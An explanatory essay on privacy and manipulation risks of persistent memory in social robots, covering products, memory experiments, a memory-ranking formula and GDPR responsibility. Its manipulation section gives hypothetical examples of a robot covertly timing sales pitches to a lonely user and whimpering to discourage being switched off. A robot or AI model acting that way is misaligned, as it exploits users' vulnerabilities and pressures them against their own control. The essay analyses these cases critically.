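# Privacy and manipulation risks of persistent memory in social robots

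## Social robots, their memory and the people they record

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social behaviour. Families keep them on desks and in children's bedrooms, older people who live alone talk to them, and at least one company takes orders for a humanoid that walks around the house doing chores. Many social robots now have persistent memory, which is information about people that the robot keeps after one interaction and uses in later ones. This lets a robot ask on Friday about the hospital appointment its owner was dreading on Monday. It also creates a record of the owner's fear that other people may read, hear the robot repeat, or use.

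*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, in which the user picks settings such as the robot's voice, from adaptation, in which the robot adjusts to its surroundings, for instance by turning to face whoever is speaking. Adaptation can be stateless, meaning the software reacts to what is happening now and keeps no lasting description of anyone. A robot needs memory when its maker wants it to treat a particular person differently from one day to the next.

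### What makers say their robots remember

The smallest social robots are desk companions. Energize Lab, known for its Eilik desk pet, now also sells the keychain-sized Eiliko. The retail listing, RobotShop's *Energize Lab Eiliko Tiny AI Charm Bot*, advertises a "lasting bond" and a personalised experience. In October 2026, news outlets reported that a security researcher had been able to read the company's records behind this personalisation. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the service had analysed conversations to compile names, ages, birthdays, occupations, relationships and personality traits. One entry described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated".

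Toy companies make similar promises. In Dezeen's *Sweekar is world's "first emotionally intelligent" pocket-sized pet*, the company Takway says its toy Sweekar has a "long-term emotional memory" for preferences, moods and past conversations. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund found other problems when it tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them gave sexually explicit answers, and that safety filters grew less reliable as a conversation went on.

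The best-known example for older people is ElliQ, a talking tabletop device from Intuition Robotics. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) calls it "semi-embodied" and describes its intended users as socially isolated people growing old alone at home. Intuition Robotics advertises that its agent remembers "preferences, shared experiences, relationships and routines", and the company told The Robot Report that the third version of ElliQ classifies and remembers what people say in both open-ended conversation and scripted exchanges. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ElliQ greets one user, Anthony Niemiec, every morning and asks how he slept, and a year of his answers would amount to a health diary.

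Mobile home robots can also move and see. 1X sells NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. On its order page, *NEO Home Robot*, the company says NEO can tell when someone is addressing it and can recognise the ingredients on a kitchen counter. According to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*, NEO's memory lets it "recall past context and adapt its responses over time".

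Some newer robots are built solely for companionship. The U1, a lifelike humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, drew more than 13,000 reservations before it went on sale in July 2026. Its promised abilities include recognising emotions and remembering conversations for months, according to Perfil's *Salieron a la venta robots hiperrealistas que prometen "amor eterno"* (2026). Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the sales pitch "It will never betray you". A prototype called Familiar, which former iRobot chief executive Colin Angle unveiled in May 2026, has a personality that develops as the relationship deepens, according to Banino (2026) in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*.

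A buyer learns little from these sales claims about what the company stores. The only length of time in them, "for months," is a boast about capacity rather than a retention period, which is how long a company keeps a given kind of data before deleting it.

### What the record consists of

If Maria tells her robot on Tuesday that her knee hurt on the stairs, a stored record of that conversation is an episodic memory, which is a memory of a particular past event. If the software then notes that Maria has trouble walking, that note belongs to her profile, the set of lasting statements about a person's age, habits or traits. Some profile entries come from the person and some are the software's guesses. The line about the customer service worker's distrust of her family reads like a guess, though the quoted entry doesn't mark it as one.

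To find relevant memories later, many systems turn each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it and lets software find similar items. A remark about the garden steps may then retrieve an earlier one about the knee, even though the two share no words. Embeddings are one part of the system that determines what a robot keeps and retrieves.

The robot also has to recognise Maria as the speaker. For that it needs a biometric template, a numerical description of her face or voice, which someone has to store under a name or label. Engineers call this step enrolment. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. In a robot with memory, each false match can cause one person's words to be stored under another's name, or lead the robot to mention Maria's knee to a visitor.

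All of this can happen on the robot itself (on-device processing), or the robot can send the data to a data centre that the maker runs or rents. A buyer cannot tell which by looking at the robot.

### Owners, household members and bystanders

A robot often records someone else more than the person who paid for it. The owner is whoever bought the robot or holds its account. A household member lives with the robot but may not have chosen it. A bystander is a visitor or passer-by the robot senses who neither owns it nor lives with it.

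Suppose a daughter buys a care companion for her father and keeps the account in her own name. She wants to know whether he is eating properly, and he may prefer that she didn't. Both wishes are reasonable, but a detailed record favours hers over his. A parent who buys a talking toy is in much the same position, except that the child is less able to object.

People who live with the robot also can't get away from it by going home, as a visitor can. HRI Value Compass' *Privacy* summarises focus groups which suggest that people may need guaranteed time without a robot present, even if they can switch it off whenever they like. An off switch protects only people who know how to use it and feel entitled to, and a father who thinks of the robot as his daughter's may not feel entitled to.

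Bystanders benefit least from a social robot's memory and know least about it. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) sets out what the company collects about "our Users" and treats use of the service as agreement. A visiting friend has not read the policy and, on any ordinary understanding, has not used the service. In public places, it can be hard even to find out whom to ask. In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, security researcher Brittany Postnikoff describes guide robots at Incheon airport in 2019 that scanned boarding passes and took travellers' photographs. Postnikoff knew what to look for, but found no privacy policy for the robots on the websites of the airport or the manufacturer, LG, and no statement of which company was responsible for the data. European data protection law calls this missing party the controller, meaning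 whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

### Why a robot differs from a phone or a speaker

Privacy concerns about social robots predate the products. An exploratory experiment in 2007 started from the idea of a robot butler, which must know its user's needs to meet them and so could collect a lot of personal data. The researchers took 12 people through a scenario in which a robot's disclosure of personal information became an issue, and asked what safeguards they would want. A few years later, the legal scholar Ryan Calo set out three concerns in the chapter *Robots and Privacy*. He argued that robots increase the capacity for direct surveillance because they can go where people cannot, that they give hackers and governments new access to the home, and that they have a social meaning because people react to them as though someone were there. In a summary reposted by the Lifeboat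 Foundation, Calo suggests that limits on police use and security requirements could ease the first two concerns, and admits that the third is harder to address. Rueben and Smart (2016) later surveyed research on such questions and treated it as a field of its own, privacy-sensitive robotics.

Robots differ most plainly from phones and smart speakers in how they move. A phone goes where its owner carries it and a smart speaker stays on its shelf, but robots, as Calo (2015) writes in *Robot-Sized Gaps in Surveillance Law*, "proactively explore the physical world". A robot that follows someone from the kitchen to the bedroom can record who was in which room and when, without being told.

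A social robot also senses people who never speak to it. A smart speaker does too, to a degree, but a robot such as NEO has cameras as well as microphones. To work out whether someone is addressing it, a robot must first process the speech of people who are not. Its designers decide what happens to that speech afterwards. If the robot stores it, its memory will include people who never took part in a conversation with it.

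The claim that robots invite people to confide in them needs more care. Calo, writing for Stanford CIS, draws on the late Clifford Nass, whose research programme Computers As Social Actors studied how people apply social habits to machines. In the reposted summary, Calo expects the record of life with a social machine to hold things "that would make a psychotherapist jealous". Postnikoff likewise holds that a lifelike shape makes people less wary. In a 2017 experiment that Postnikoff cites, students repeatedly let a robot disguised as a delivery machine into a locked dormitory, although some remarked that it could be carrying a bomb.

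The experiments on embodiment give only partial support. Andriella and colleagues cite a review of 65 studies in which people perceived physically present robots more favourably than virtual ones. The results on trust conflict. One team found no difference between a robot and its on-screen twin, and another found none between a robot and a smart speaker, but in healthcare settings people trusted a robot more than a tablet and were more willing to follow its instructions. None of these findings measures how much people confide. The Eiliko records are more direct evidence. The researcher who got into them searched for the word "suicide" and retrieved passages in which users had asked the keychain-sized robot about death. The records do not show whether those users would have told a chatbot on a phone just as much.

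### Privacy as a matter of where information goes

Most of what people say at home is neither secret nor meant for everyone, so a rule that a robot should keep secrets is not much use if the robot hears nearly everything. Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, fits this situation better. On this account, each setting has norms about which flows of information from one party to another are proper, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the condition of transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the "transmission principle".

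Suppose a neighbour mentions in the owner's kitchen that she has lost her job, and the owner's robot stores the remark. A week later the owner's brother asks how the neighbour is getting on, and the robot tells him about the job. In this flow of information, the robot is the sender, the brother is the recipient, the neighbour is the subject, and her employment is the type of information. The flow breaks the condition under which she spoke, which was in confidence to a friend. Nobody would have a complaint if the robot had instead reminded the owner, who was in the room when she said it. Telling the brother would have been a kindness if the neighbour had asked the owner to spread the word because she was looking for work.

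The stored fact is identical in all three versions, so a designer cannot solve the problem by sorting facts into sensitive and harmless ones. A memory that holds only "neighbour lost job" has also discarded the detail that determines the answer. Researchers began studying this kind of flow rather late. *What should a robot disclose about me?* says earlier work focused on data collection, secure storage and abstract risks from third parties, and instead examines what a robot should reveal about one person to another specific person.

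Contextual integrity covers only information. *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots* argues that robot ethics in general is too narrow in the same way, because a field that treats privacy as the proper distribution of information cannot identify some of the harms a household companion may do. One of these is the loss of solitude that Calo describes. A robot that interrupts someone's time alone reduces their privacy even if it deletes every recording that night. The informational account covers most of what matters in decisions about memory, but even with a perfect deletion policy, the father in the earlier example could not get away from the robot.

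### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

A robot's record of a person can be used to manipulate them, as well as leaked. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". It distinguishes this from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. Persuasion offers reasons or resistible incentives and leaves the choice with the other person. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though the coerced person still understands what is happening and why they gave in. A manipulated person understands this only partly or not at all.

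Suppose a robot's memory shows that a widower is loneliest on Sunday evenings, and its maker sells a premium subscription with longer conversations. The maker would be persuading him if the robot told him openly that he has mentioned finding Sundays hard, that the subscription exists, what it costs and who profits. The maker would be coercing him if it disabled his medication reminders until he subscribed. It would be manipulating him if the robot brought up the subscription in a warm voice every Sunday at eight and he never learned why the timing always seemed right, even if everything the robot said was true. Susser and colleagues argue that deception is a common tool of manipulation, but that manipulation does not require a false belief.

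Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Uber sent drivers who were about to log off messages urging them to keep going until they reached an arbitrary earnings figure. They judge that this was not manipulative, because the pressure was in plain view and hardly targeted. They suggest it would become manipulative if the company secretly matched the figure to a driver's upcoming bills. That would require knowledge of the individual, which a persistent memory supplies.

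Strictly, their definition requires only that the influence be hidden. Exploiting a person's weaknesses and targeting the individual are means of making it stronger. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation. This narrower definition suits robots better because much harmless influence goes unnoticed, such as a robot speaking softly at bedtime, and a robot designed to announce all of it would be unbearable.

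The definition still has two problems. First, some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden and define it instead as careless influence, which can happen in full view. Many people would call a robot manipulative if it drooped and whimpered whenever its owner reached for the off switch, even though it hid nothing. Second, Susser and colleagues hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden, but a robot's software could learn from sales figures that Sunday at eight is the best time to sell without any engineer having chosen the hour. Their notion of a manipulative practice helps with this second problem because it covers any strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company would have trouble claiming that it didn't expect manipulation if it trained a robot to sell, gave it a memory of its users' low moments and never checked how the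 robot used that memory.

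## Deciding what the robot needs to remember

A robot cannot leak or misuse what it never stored, so the surest protection is to store less. But makers have a good reason to resist that advice, because people expect someone they have talked to before to remember them, and they may expect the same of a machine that looks at them and uses their name. Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Not Forgotten* as an implicit social contract, under which people who share something about themselves expect the robot to retain it. The language models behind most robot conversation keep nothing from one session to the next, so a robot can remember its owner only if an engineer adds a memory.

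*Deliberate memory display can enhance conveyed value* summarises research by Ray and colleagues, who found that when people forget someone's characteristics, or a past meeting with them, they signal that the person matters less. The effect appeared in daily life, in laboratory encounters and in onlookers' judgements. The University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it* quotes Ray as saying that people usually excuse such lapses and that each does little harm, but that "there is still a measurable negative impact". Several teams have since tested whether a robot's memory matters to people in the same way.

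### Children and a robot that remembers

*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations* (Leite, Pereira and Lehman, 2017) describes an early test by Disney Research. Each of 67 children aged 4 to 10 talked four times to PIPER, a robot torso standing in a corridor, during a session of about an hour. Between conversations, the children made up a superhero story, played a video game and helped cartoon characters solve problems. A hidden human operator picked what the child had said from a menu, and software chose PIPER's replies.

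In the control group, PIPER remembered nothing and had to ask each time what the child had just done. In the persistence group, it welcomed children back and referred to the activity they had told it about. In the "pro-active persistence" group, it also volunteered opinions that matched the child's own, and in the last conversation it guessed the child's favourite activity.

Memory did not help every child. Average liking for PIPER rose slightly, from 4.34 to 4.54 on a five-point scale, with no overall difference between the groups. Among children aged 7 to 10, it rose most when the robot was pro-active (3.91 to 4.46). Among children aged 4 to 6, it rose only when PIPER remembered nothing (4.14 to 4.64), perhaps because simple questions and answers suited them or because they did not catch the references to earlier talks. The children also awarded a sticker to the smartest of three robots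 they had met. PIPER won 16 stickers and lost 6 in the pro-active group, compared with 9 and 13 in the control group. Leite and colleagues report this result as statistically significant, but their chi-squared value (5.24, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Children of every age liked PIPER's guess about their favourite activity. In that last conversation, children in the pro-active group showed more pleasure than those in the persistence group, though not reliably more than the control group. PIPER based the guess on ratings the children had given after each activity, using a row of smiley faces out of the robot's sight, which a network had passed on to it. So the most successful use of memory in the experiment was an inference from information the children had never told the robot, and it was occasionally wrong.

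*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024) studied 113 children who practised multiplication with a small humanoid robot. The robot visited their schools for three sessions in one week and returned nine months later. On its return, it greeted about half of the children with a recap of five interests or preferences they had told it about. These children then reported a stronger relationship with the robot than the others did. The difference was modest, at d = 0.37. (The statistic d is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The two groups had not differed reliably before the break.

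Some of the robot's stored data was probably no longer useful by the last session. About 60% of the personalised exercises in that session used answers from nine months earlier, and children no longer found personalised exercises more interesting than generic ones. Ligthart and colleagues suspect that the children's interests had changed, or that some had named a favourite animal only because the robot asked. Of the interviewed children whose robot had no memory, 19% wrongly believed that it had recalled something about them, and another 38% felt remembered but couldn't say why. A friendly manner can evidently go some way towards making children feel remembered without any stored data, although a maker who relied on this would be profiting from the children's mistake.

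Leite and colleagues describe an experiment by Hastie and others with an artificial tutor that sometimes referred back to a previous session. Students learned more when it did, but they liked it less and found its instructions harder to follow.

### Adults and the robot head Kim

For adults, the most direct evidence comes from Aschenbrenner and colleagues, who built a memory for Kim, a humanoid robot head that talks and moves its face. Participants answered a questionnaire about their name, comfort food, hobby, morning drink, dream destination and a kind of music they disliked. The researchers typed these answers into Kim's memory and filmed the head responding to six prompts. A week later, each participant watched two videos, one in which Kim gave generic replies, such as suggesting they order pizza, and one in which it used their answers, for example by suggesting ramen to a participant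 who had called it a comfort meal.

The 43 people who finished the study rated Kim on a standard questionnaire of 16 adjectives, each scored from 1 to 7. Sociability rose from 3.77 without memory to 4.40 with it (d = 0.60). Trustworthiness rose the most, from 3.21 to 4.09, which matters for persuasion as well as comfort. Disturbance, which covers words such as "creepy" and "uncanny", was almost the same without memory (4.22) and with it (4.23). In the end, 27 people preferred the version that remembered and 16 preferred the one that didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

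A maker could easily read too much into the disturbance result. Nobody in the study spoke to Kim, and most of the participants were students at one university. They had typed in the facts themselves a week earlier, and they were facts they might tell a barista. No relative or visitor was there to overhear. Aschenbrenner and colleagues accept that people might react differently if a robot unexpectedly recalled something sensitive in a live conversation, and that any software able to add a personal detail to a reply might have done as well as theirs.

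Other experiments share these weaknesses or give a less favourable result. *M2HRI* (Hasan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed 15 online viewers videos of a person talking to two small humanoid robots that either had long-term memory or did not. Viewers saw a very large difference in how aware the robots were of the person's preferences (d = 3.27) and a smaller one in how natural the conversation was (d = 0.80). The preferences were again things like a favourite colour.

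In *How to express social presence* (Sievers and Russwinkel, 2026), 32 people talked to real robots for two or three minutes at a time. One of the robots, a Pepper humanoid, could recall a chat from a few minutes earlier. Memory did not make it seem more sociable or strengthen people's sense of being with another person. People did rate the robot as less disturbing when it remembered, with the score falling from 8.19 to 6.78 on a scale from 4 to 28, but they always met the remembering version second, so they may have got used to it.

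The robots in these studies achieved their effects with very little data. Kim had five preferences and a name, the maths tutor recapped five interests, and PIPER had information about what a child had been doing for the past hour. This is fair evidence that a few harmless facts can make a robot more likeable to some people. The experiments did not test the effect of storing months of conversation, so they don't give a company grounds for doing it.

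### From a spoken sentence to a stored memory

But the memory software in these robots can hold far more than five preferences. Kim's system is a good example because Aschenbrenner and colleagues published its workings in full. In ordinary use, the robot's owner, Maria, might tell it that her husband has died.

Speech recognition software turns Maria's voice into text. An OpenAI service converts the text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and a local database stores the text and embedding together. A language model also scores Maria's emotional state from -1 to +1 on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited), and both scores go into the record. The storage happens in the background, so Maria doesn't have to wait for it.

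When she next speaks, the software makes an embedding of her sentence and searches the database for similar entries. It ranks the results and pastes the best few into the prompt, which is the text the language model uses to write a reply. The prompt includes an instruction to use the memories naturally and not all at once. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. The search adds about 0.7 seconds to the conversation.

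In this sequence, the robot saves every turn of the conversation to the database without first judging whether it is worth keeping. It selects what to use only at retrieval. The local database is also less private than it sounds, because the robot sends Maria's words to OpenAI for embedding and puts her retrieved memories into the prompt of an OpenAI model.

### How Kim ranks memories

The search first collects three times as many entries as it needs, purely by similarity. It then gives each of them a score, R:

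R = 50 × similarity + S

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. S is what Aschenbrenner and colleagues call memory strength:

S = (3 × T + 2 × A + 1.5 × L) × E

- T is for time since storage. It starts at 1, loses 0.1 a day and reaches zero after ten days.
- A is for access. It equals ln(1 + N), where N is the number of times the system has retrieved the memory and ln is the natural logarithm. A memory never retrieved has A = 0, and one retrieved five times has A = 1.79.
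- L is for last use. It starts at 1, loses 0.05 for each day since the last retrieval and reaches zero after twenty days.
- E is for emotion. It equals 1 + 0.5 × √(v² + a²), where v is valence and a is arousal. A neutral remark has E = 1, and the highest possible value is 1.71.

(The published version also stops S from falling below zero, which makes no difference because none of the terms can be negative.)

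This morning, Maria mentioned that the garden centre now opens on Sundays. A month ago, she told the robot that her husband had died and that they used to go to the garden centre together. The system has retrieved that older memory five times, most recently more than twenty days ago. Now she asks what she might do on Sunday, and both memories have a similarity of 0.5 to her question.

The remark about opening hours is new, neutral and unused. If we count the moment of storage as its last use, T and L are both 1, A is 0 and E is 1. That gives S = 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and R = 25 + 4.5 = 29.5.

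For the bereavement, T and L have both fallen to zero, leaving only A multiplied by E. Kim instructs the language model to count sad news such as a death as negative arousal, so grief can score -1 on both scales and reach the maximum multiplier. That gives S = 2 × 1.79 × 1.71, or about 6.1, and R = 31.1. The robot's reply to a question about the weekend will therefore start from her husband's death. Without the emotional multiplier, the bereavement would have had S = 3.6, and the opening hours would have come first.

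Aschenbrenner and colleagues describe S as a tie-breaker, and it is close to being one in this example, where the garden centre would have won if its similarity had been 0.04 higher. But S reaches 13.8 for a fresh, highly emotional memory that the system has already retrieved five times, and this has the same effect as an extra 0.28 of similarity.

Under this formula, fading lowers a memory's rank without erasing it. After twenty days, a remark the system has never retrieved has S = 0, but it is still in the database, and a close enough question will bring it back. At a similarity of 0.6, it scores 30 and ranks above this morning's news about the garden centre. Product descriptions can obscure this. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, finds that systems differ in what they mean by forgetting, and that one memory component treats it as a model of how memories fade. A thief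 or a court could still read a record that has faded in this sense, until someone deletes it.

The other consequence is that the robot brings up painful disclosures more readily than ordinary ones. Joy and excitement get the same multiplier as grief, but people probably mind less when a robot brings those up. The access term makes the effect last because it grows with every retrieval and never shrinks, so each time the robot brings up the bereavement, it becomes a little more likely to do so again. An old memory with the maximum emotional score needs only three retrievals to permanently outrank a new neutral remark of equal similarity, while an old neutral memory needs nine.

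Aschenbrenner and colleagues expected that weighting memories by emotion would make recall more natural. It could also prevent serious mistakes, since a robot that suggested Maria take her late husband along on Sunday would be worse than one with no memory. But to avoid that mistake, the robot only needs to remember that he has died, without a score that brings up his death in conversations about other things. The Kim experiment can't settle whether emotional weighting is worthwhile, because the researchers entered harmless preferences by hand and didn't test the fading or the emotional scoring.

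In some designs, what the robot stores depends on people's emotions. *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (Kang, Voloshynovskiy and Magnenat Thalmann, 2026) describes a system that estimates eight states, including sadness, fear and contempt, from the most prominent face in view. If any of them passes a threshold, or if the scene looks unlike those already stored, the system saves the picture with a written caption and embeddings of both. Its choices matched people's ratings of which moments were memorable better than the raters matched one another, but it also photographs people when they are upset, along with anyone standing next to them.

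### Taking an inventory

*Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) treats how much a companion robot should collect as an open research question, but a team with a product to ship still has to decide. One method is to list everything the robot would store and ask, for each item, which function would fail without it. The answer has to name something the robot does for someone, such as asking how a hospital appointment went. "Personalisation" is too vague to count. If nobody can name a function that needs the item, the robot should not store it.

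The table applies this test to the companion robot a daughter buys for her father. Biometric templates also belong on the list, although whether the robot should recognise anyone is a larger decision.

| What the robot could store | What fails without it | A smaller record that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings: sound, video, photographs | Answering questions about how something looked or sounded | None, once the robot has replied |
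| Transcripts | Quoting him word for word | A short summary |
| Episodic memories | Asking how the appointment went; saying where he left his keys | The event and its date, until the robot has asked |
| Profile facts | Using his name; suggesting meals he can eat | The facts he chose to give |
| Inferences, such as "lonely on Sundays" | Little that a question to him would not restore | His own answer |
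| Maps | Finding the kitchen and the charger | A floor plan with no log of who was where |

Raw recordings are the hardest to justify keeping. Kang and colleagues store pictures because captions leave out details, so a robot with only captions may be unable to say what colour someone's scarf was. That ability is useful, but a care companion doesn't need it. A robot can also respond to what it sees without keeping the images afterwards. Sievers and Russwinkel gave one of their robots a camera that took a picture every four seconds so that it could comment on people's clothes, and they kept no images after the conversation ended.

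Teams often keep transcripts out of habit. In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, software summarised each conversation and gave the robot only the summary at the next meeting, partly to imitate human forgetfulness. But each person's file still held the conversation history, with the summary added at the end. Researchers may need that history for their analysis. In a product built the same way, the robot would seem to have forgotten the details while its maker still had them, and the maker could delete the transcript without affecting anything the robot does.

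Episodic memories pass the test more often, since a robot cannot say where it put the keys without a record of putting them there. But it does not need to keep every episode. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) gave the humanoid ARMAR-7 a memory in which each entry has a default lifetime. When that time runs out, a language model checks whether the entry is still relevant and deletes it if not. This made the memory 45% smaller but at first roughly halved the robot's success in answering questions about its past. Users then told the system which missing details they had wanted, and it turned this feedback into rules about what to keep. In simulated household tasks with short histories, its answers to a second round of questions were about as good as those of a system that forgot nothing. However, the method was designed to save storage and computing time, and its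 rules keep whatever users ask about, which may include private information about other people, such as neighbours.

The source of a profile fact matters as much as its content. The daughter could type in her father's life story before the robot arrives, but he might find it strange to hear about his childhood from a machine he has just met. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), a relative and another outsider objected to preloading such facts. They wanted the robot to find its own topics and learn about residents by talking to them, partly to avoid awkward moments. If the father tells the robot something himself, he also knows that the robot has that information. He may still change his mind, but a robot that occasionally checks whether he still likes fishing will avoid the stale preferences that Ligthart and colleagues encountered.

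Of the things a robot might remember, its inferences about the user deserve the most suspicion. According to *A Life of Its Own*, some companion systems record only what the user said, while others also record conclusions that the user never confirmed and may not agree with. One companion, N.E.K.O, keeps only conversations the user took part in and notes the user's corrections. PIPER's lucky guesses show that inferences can please people, but PIPER guessed aloud, so a child could correct it immediately. If a robot silently records that its owner distrusts his family, as Eiliko's software apparently did, he has no chance to object. The robot could instead ask him and store only his answer, or store nothing.

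A robot that moves usually needs a map, and the map can even protect privacy. In the elder-care interviews, one resident was happy for the robot to come into their room and look for people, while another said it should not enter without permission. The robot can respect both wishes only if it remembers which room belongs to whom, but it does not need to remember who was in each room last night.

No team can write one inventory for every household, because the same item can be essential to one person and useless to another. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim et al., 2026) illustrates this with two users of a software assistant. Alice is working on her cooking over many months and asks about travel only in passing, while Bob is planning a honeymoon and wants the occasional recipe. The researchers simulated more than a year of conversations for 20 such users and tested whether a language model could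 tell which sessions were worth storing. Perfect selection would have helped a good deal when storage space was limited, but the best automatic method was barely better than storing everything. Storing passing sessions is the error that matters for privacy, and with one of the two small models tested, this method stored 65% of them while missing only 2% of the sessions worth keeping.

In and colleagues suggest letting people opt in to personalisation, review proposed entries before the system stores them, and edit or delete them later. A robot could seek approval by asking at the end of a conversation, "Shall I remember that your appointment is on Monday?" An owner would soon tire of approving every trivial entry, so the robot might ask only when an entry concerns health, grief, money or other people, and store nothing on those subjects unless the owner says yes.

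## Working out who is responsible under data protection law

The owner's consent is not enough when a memory concerns someone else. Suppose Maria's friend Paul comes to lunch and tells her, with her robot nearby, that he has Parkinson's disease. The robot saves the entry "Paul has Parkinson's" on a server that its maker rents. Paul has no account with the maker and has never seen its privacy policy.

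In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so the entry is Paul's personal data. It would be his even if he had said nothing near the robot and Maria had told it about his illness after he went home. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on who is responsible for the entry and on what grounds they hold it.

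### Who decided to keep the remark

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. Parties that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A company that handles personal data only on a controller's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties. These roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, even if a contract says otherwise.

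The most useful official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), which covers assistants such as those in smart speakers. It was published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities agree on how to apply the law. In one example, a bank lets customers manage their accounts by talking to an assistant. The bank is the controller because it decided to offer the service and chose how to provide it. The company that designed the assistant is the bank's processor, but if it also uses the customers' data to improve its own speech recognition, it becomes the controller for that use.

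By the same reasoning, the maker of Maria's robot is the controller for the entry about Paul. The maker decided that the robot would have a memory, what would go into it and where to keep it. Maria also made decisions when she bought the robot and put it in her kitchen. In a 2019 case about Fashion ID, an online retailer that had embedded a Facebook "Like" button in its website, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held the retailer jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, though not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. A court could see Maria's part in much the same way. In *Towards Designing Privacy-Compliant Social Robots for Use in Private Households*, Horstmann, Diekmann and colleagues also think joint responsibility is possible, because the line between a robot's producer and its controller can be unclear.

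### What the household exemption covers

Maria will rarely be legally responsible for her share of the processing, because the GDPR exempts individuals who process data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, one of the explanatory statements that precede the regulation's articles, gives correspondence, address lists and private social networking as examples. Maria may therefore write Paul's diagnosis in her diary without a legal ground.

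The leading case on the limits of this exemption is the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). Ryneš's family had suffered attacks for years, so he fixed a camera under the eaves of his house. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and only he had access to the recordings. After someone broke a window with a catapult, the footage led to two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful, and the office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming people in the street without their consent and without telling them.

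The CJEU read the exemption narrowly, stressing the word "purely", and held that a camera that covers a public space, even partly, falls outside it. This did not in itself make the camera illegal. The judges added that the law makes it possible to consider a householder's interest in protecting his family and property.

The ruling concerned the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the wording of the exemption has not changed. Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, thought the judgment might reach beyond fixed surveillance devices. A robot that follows Maria's dog onto a shared staircase, or films the street through a window, would test this. At the lunch table, though, the robot is inside Maria's private setting. The CJEU also accepted that letters and address books stay exempt even when they incidentally concern other people's private lives, and the entry about Paul fits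 that description quite well.

The answer is less clear if Paul is a plumber. Horstmann and colleagues would apply the exemption to a friend's visit, provided the owner controls the processing, but not to a craftsperson's, which is professional. This reading is open to question, because the test in *Ryneš* was whether the processing took place in the purely personal or household setting of the person doing it, and Maria is not acting professionally when she has her boiler repaired. A cautious designer would still follow their stricter reading, since courts interpret the exemption narrowly.

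The household exemption doesn't cover the maker, because it applies only to natural persons and the maker is a company. Under Recital 18, the GDPR applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing, even when the household is exempt. The maker's processing of an entry can therefore be regulated even if Maria's processing of the same entry is exempt.

If a robot keeps its whole memory on board, and its maker cannot reach that memory and has no say in its use after the sale, the maker is arguably just a producer. Recital 78 only encourages producers to take data protection into account. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that when such a robot shares nothing online and the visit is private, the exemption removes the legal risks. Even then, the robot can tell Maria's brother that Paul is ill.

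Responsibility for the entry therefore depends on how the company built the robot and who runs it. The table applies the reasoning above to five arrangements.

| Where the entry about Paul goes | Who probably answers for it under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| It stays on Maria's robot, out of the maker's reach | Nobody, while the robot stays in her private setting |
| The maker's servers, so that the robot can remember | The maker |
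| A model supplier that only returns embeddings and replies | The maker, with the supplier as its processor |
| A model supplier that also trains its own models on it | The supplier for the training, and the maker for passing it on |
| A robot that a care home runs for its residents | The care home, alone or jointly with the maker |

### On what grounds the maker could keep it

A controller needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. Three are realistic for a company that sells home robots: the person's consent, necessity for a contract with that person, and a legitimate interest that the person's interests do not override.

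Maria has a contract with the maker, which the EDPB accepts as a legal ground for processing whatever data is necessary to carry out her requests. The contract covers personalisation only where it is an intrinsic and expected part of the service. That depends on the nature of the service, what an average user would expect given how the company promotes it, and whether the service could work without personalisation. A maker that sells its robot as one that remembers its owner has a decent argument that personalisation qualifies. But the contract does not normally cover using her conversations to improve the product, and profiling her for advertising always requires consent.

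A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, applies when a company stores information on someone's device or reads information stored there. The company needs consent unless the storage or reading is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The EDPB concludes that companies should process the data of people without an account only to carry out those people's requests, and Paul made no request.

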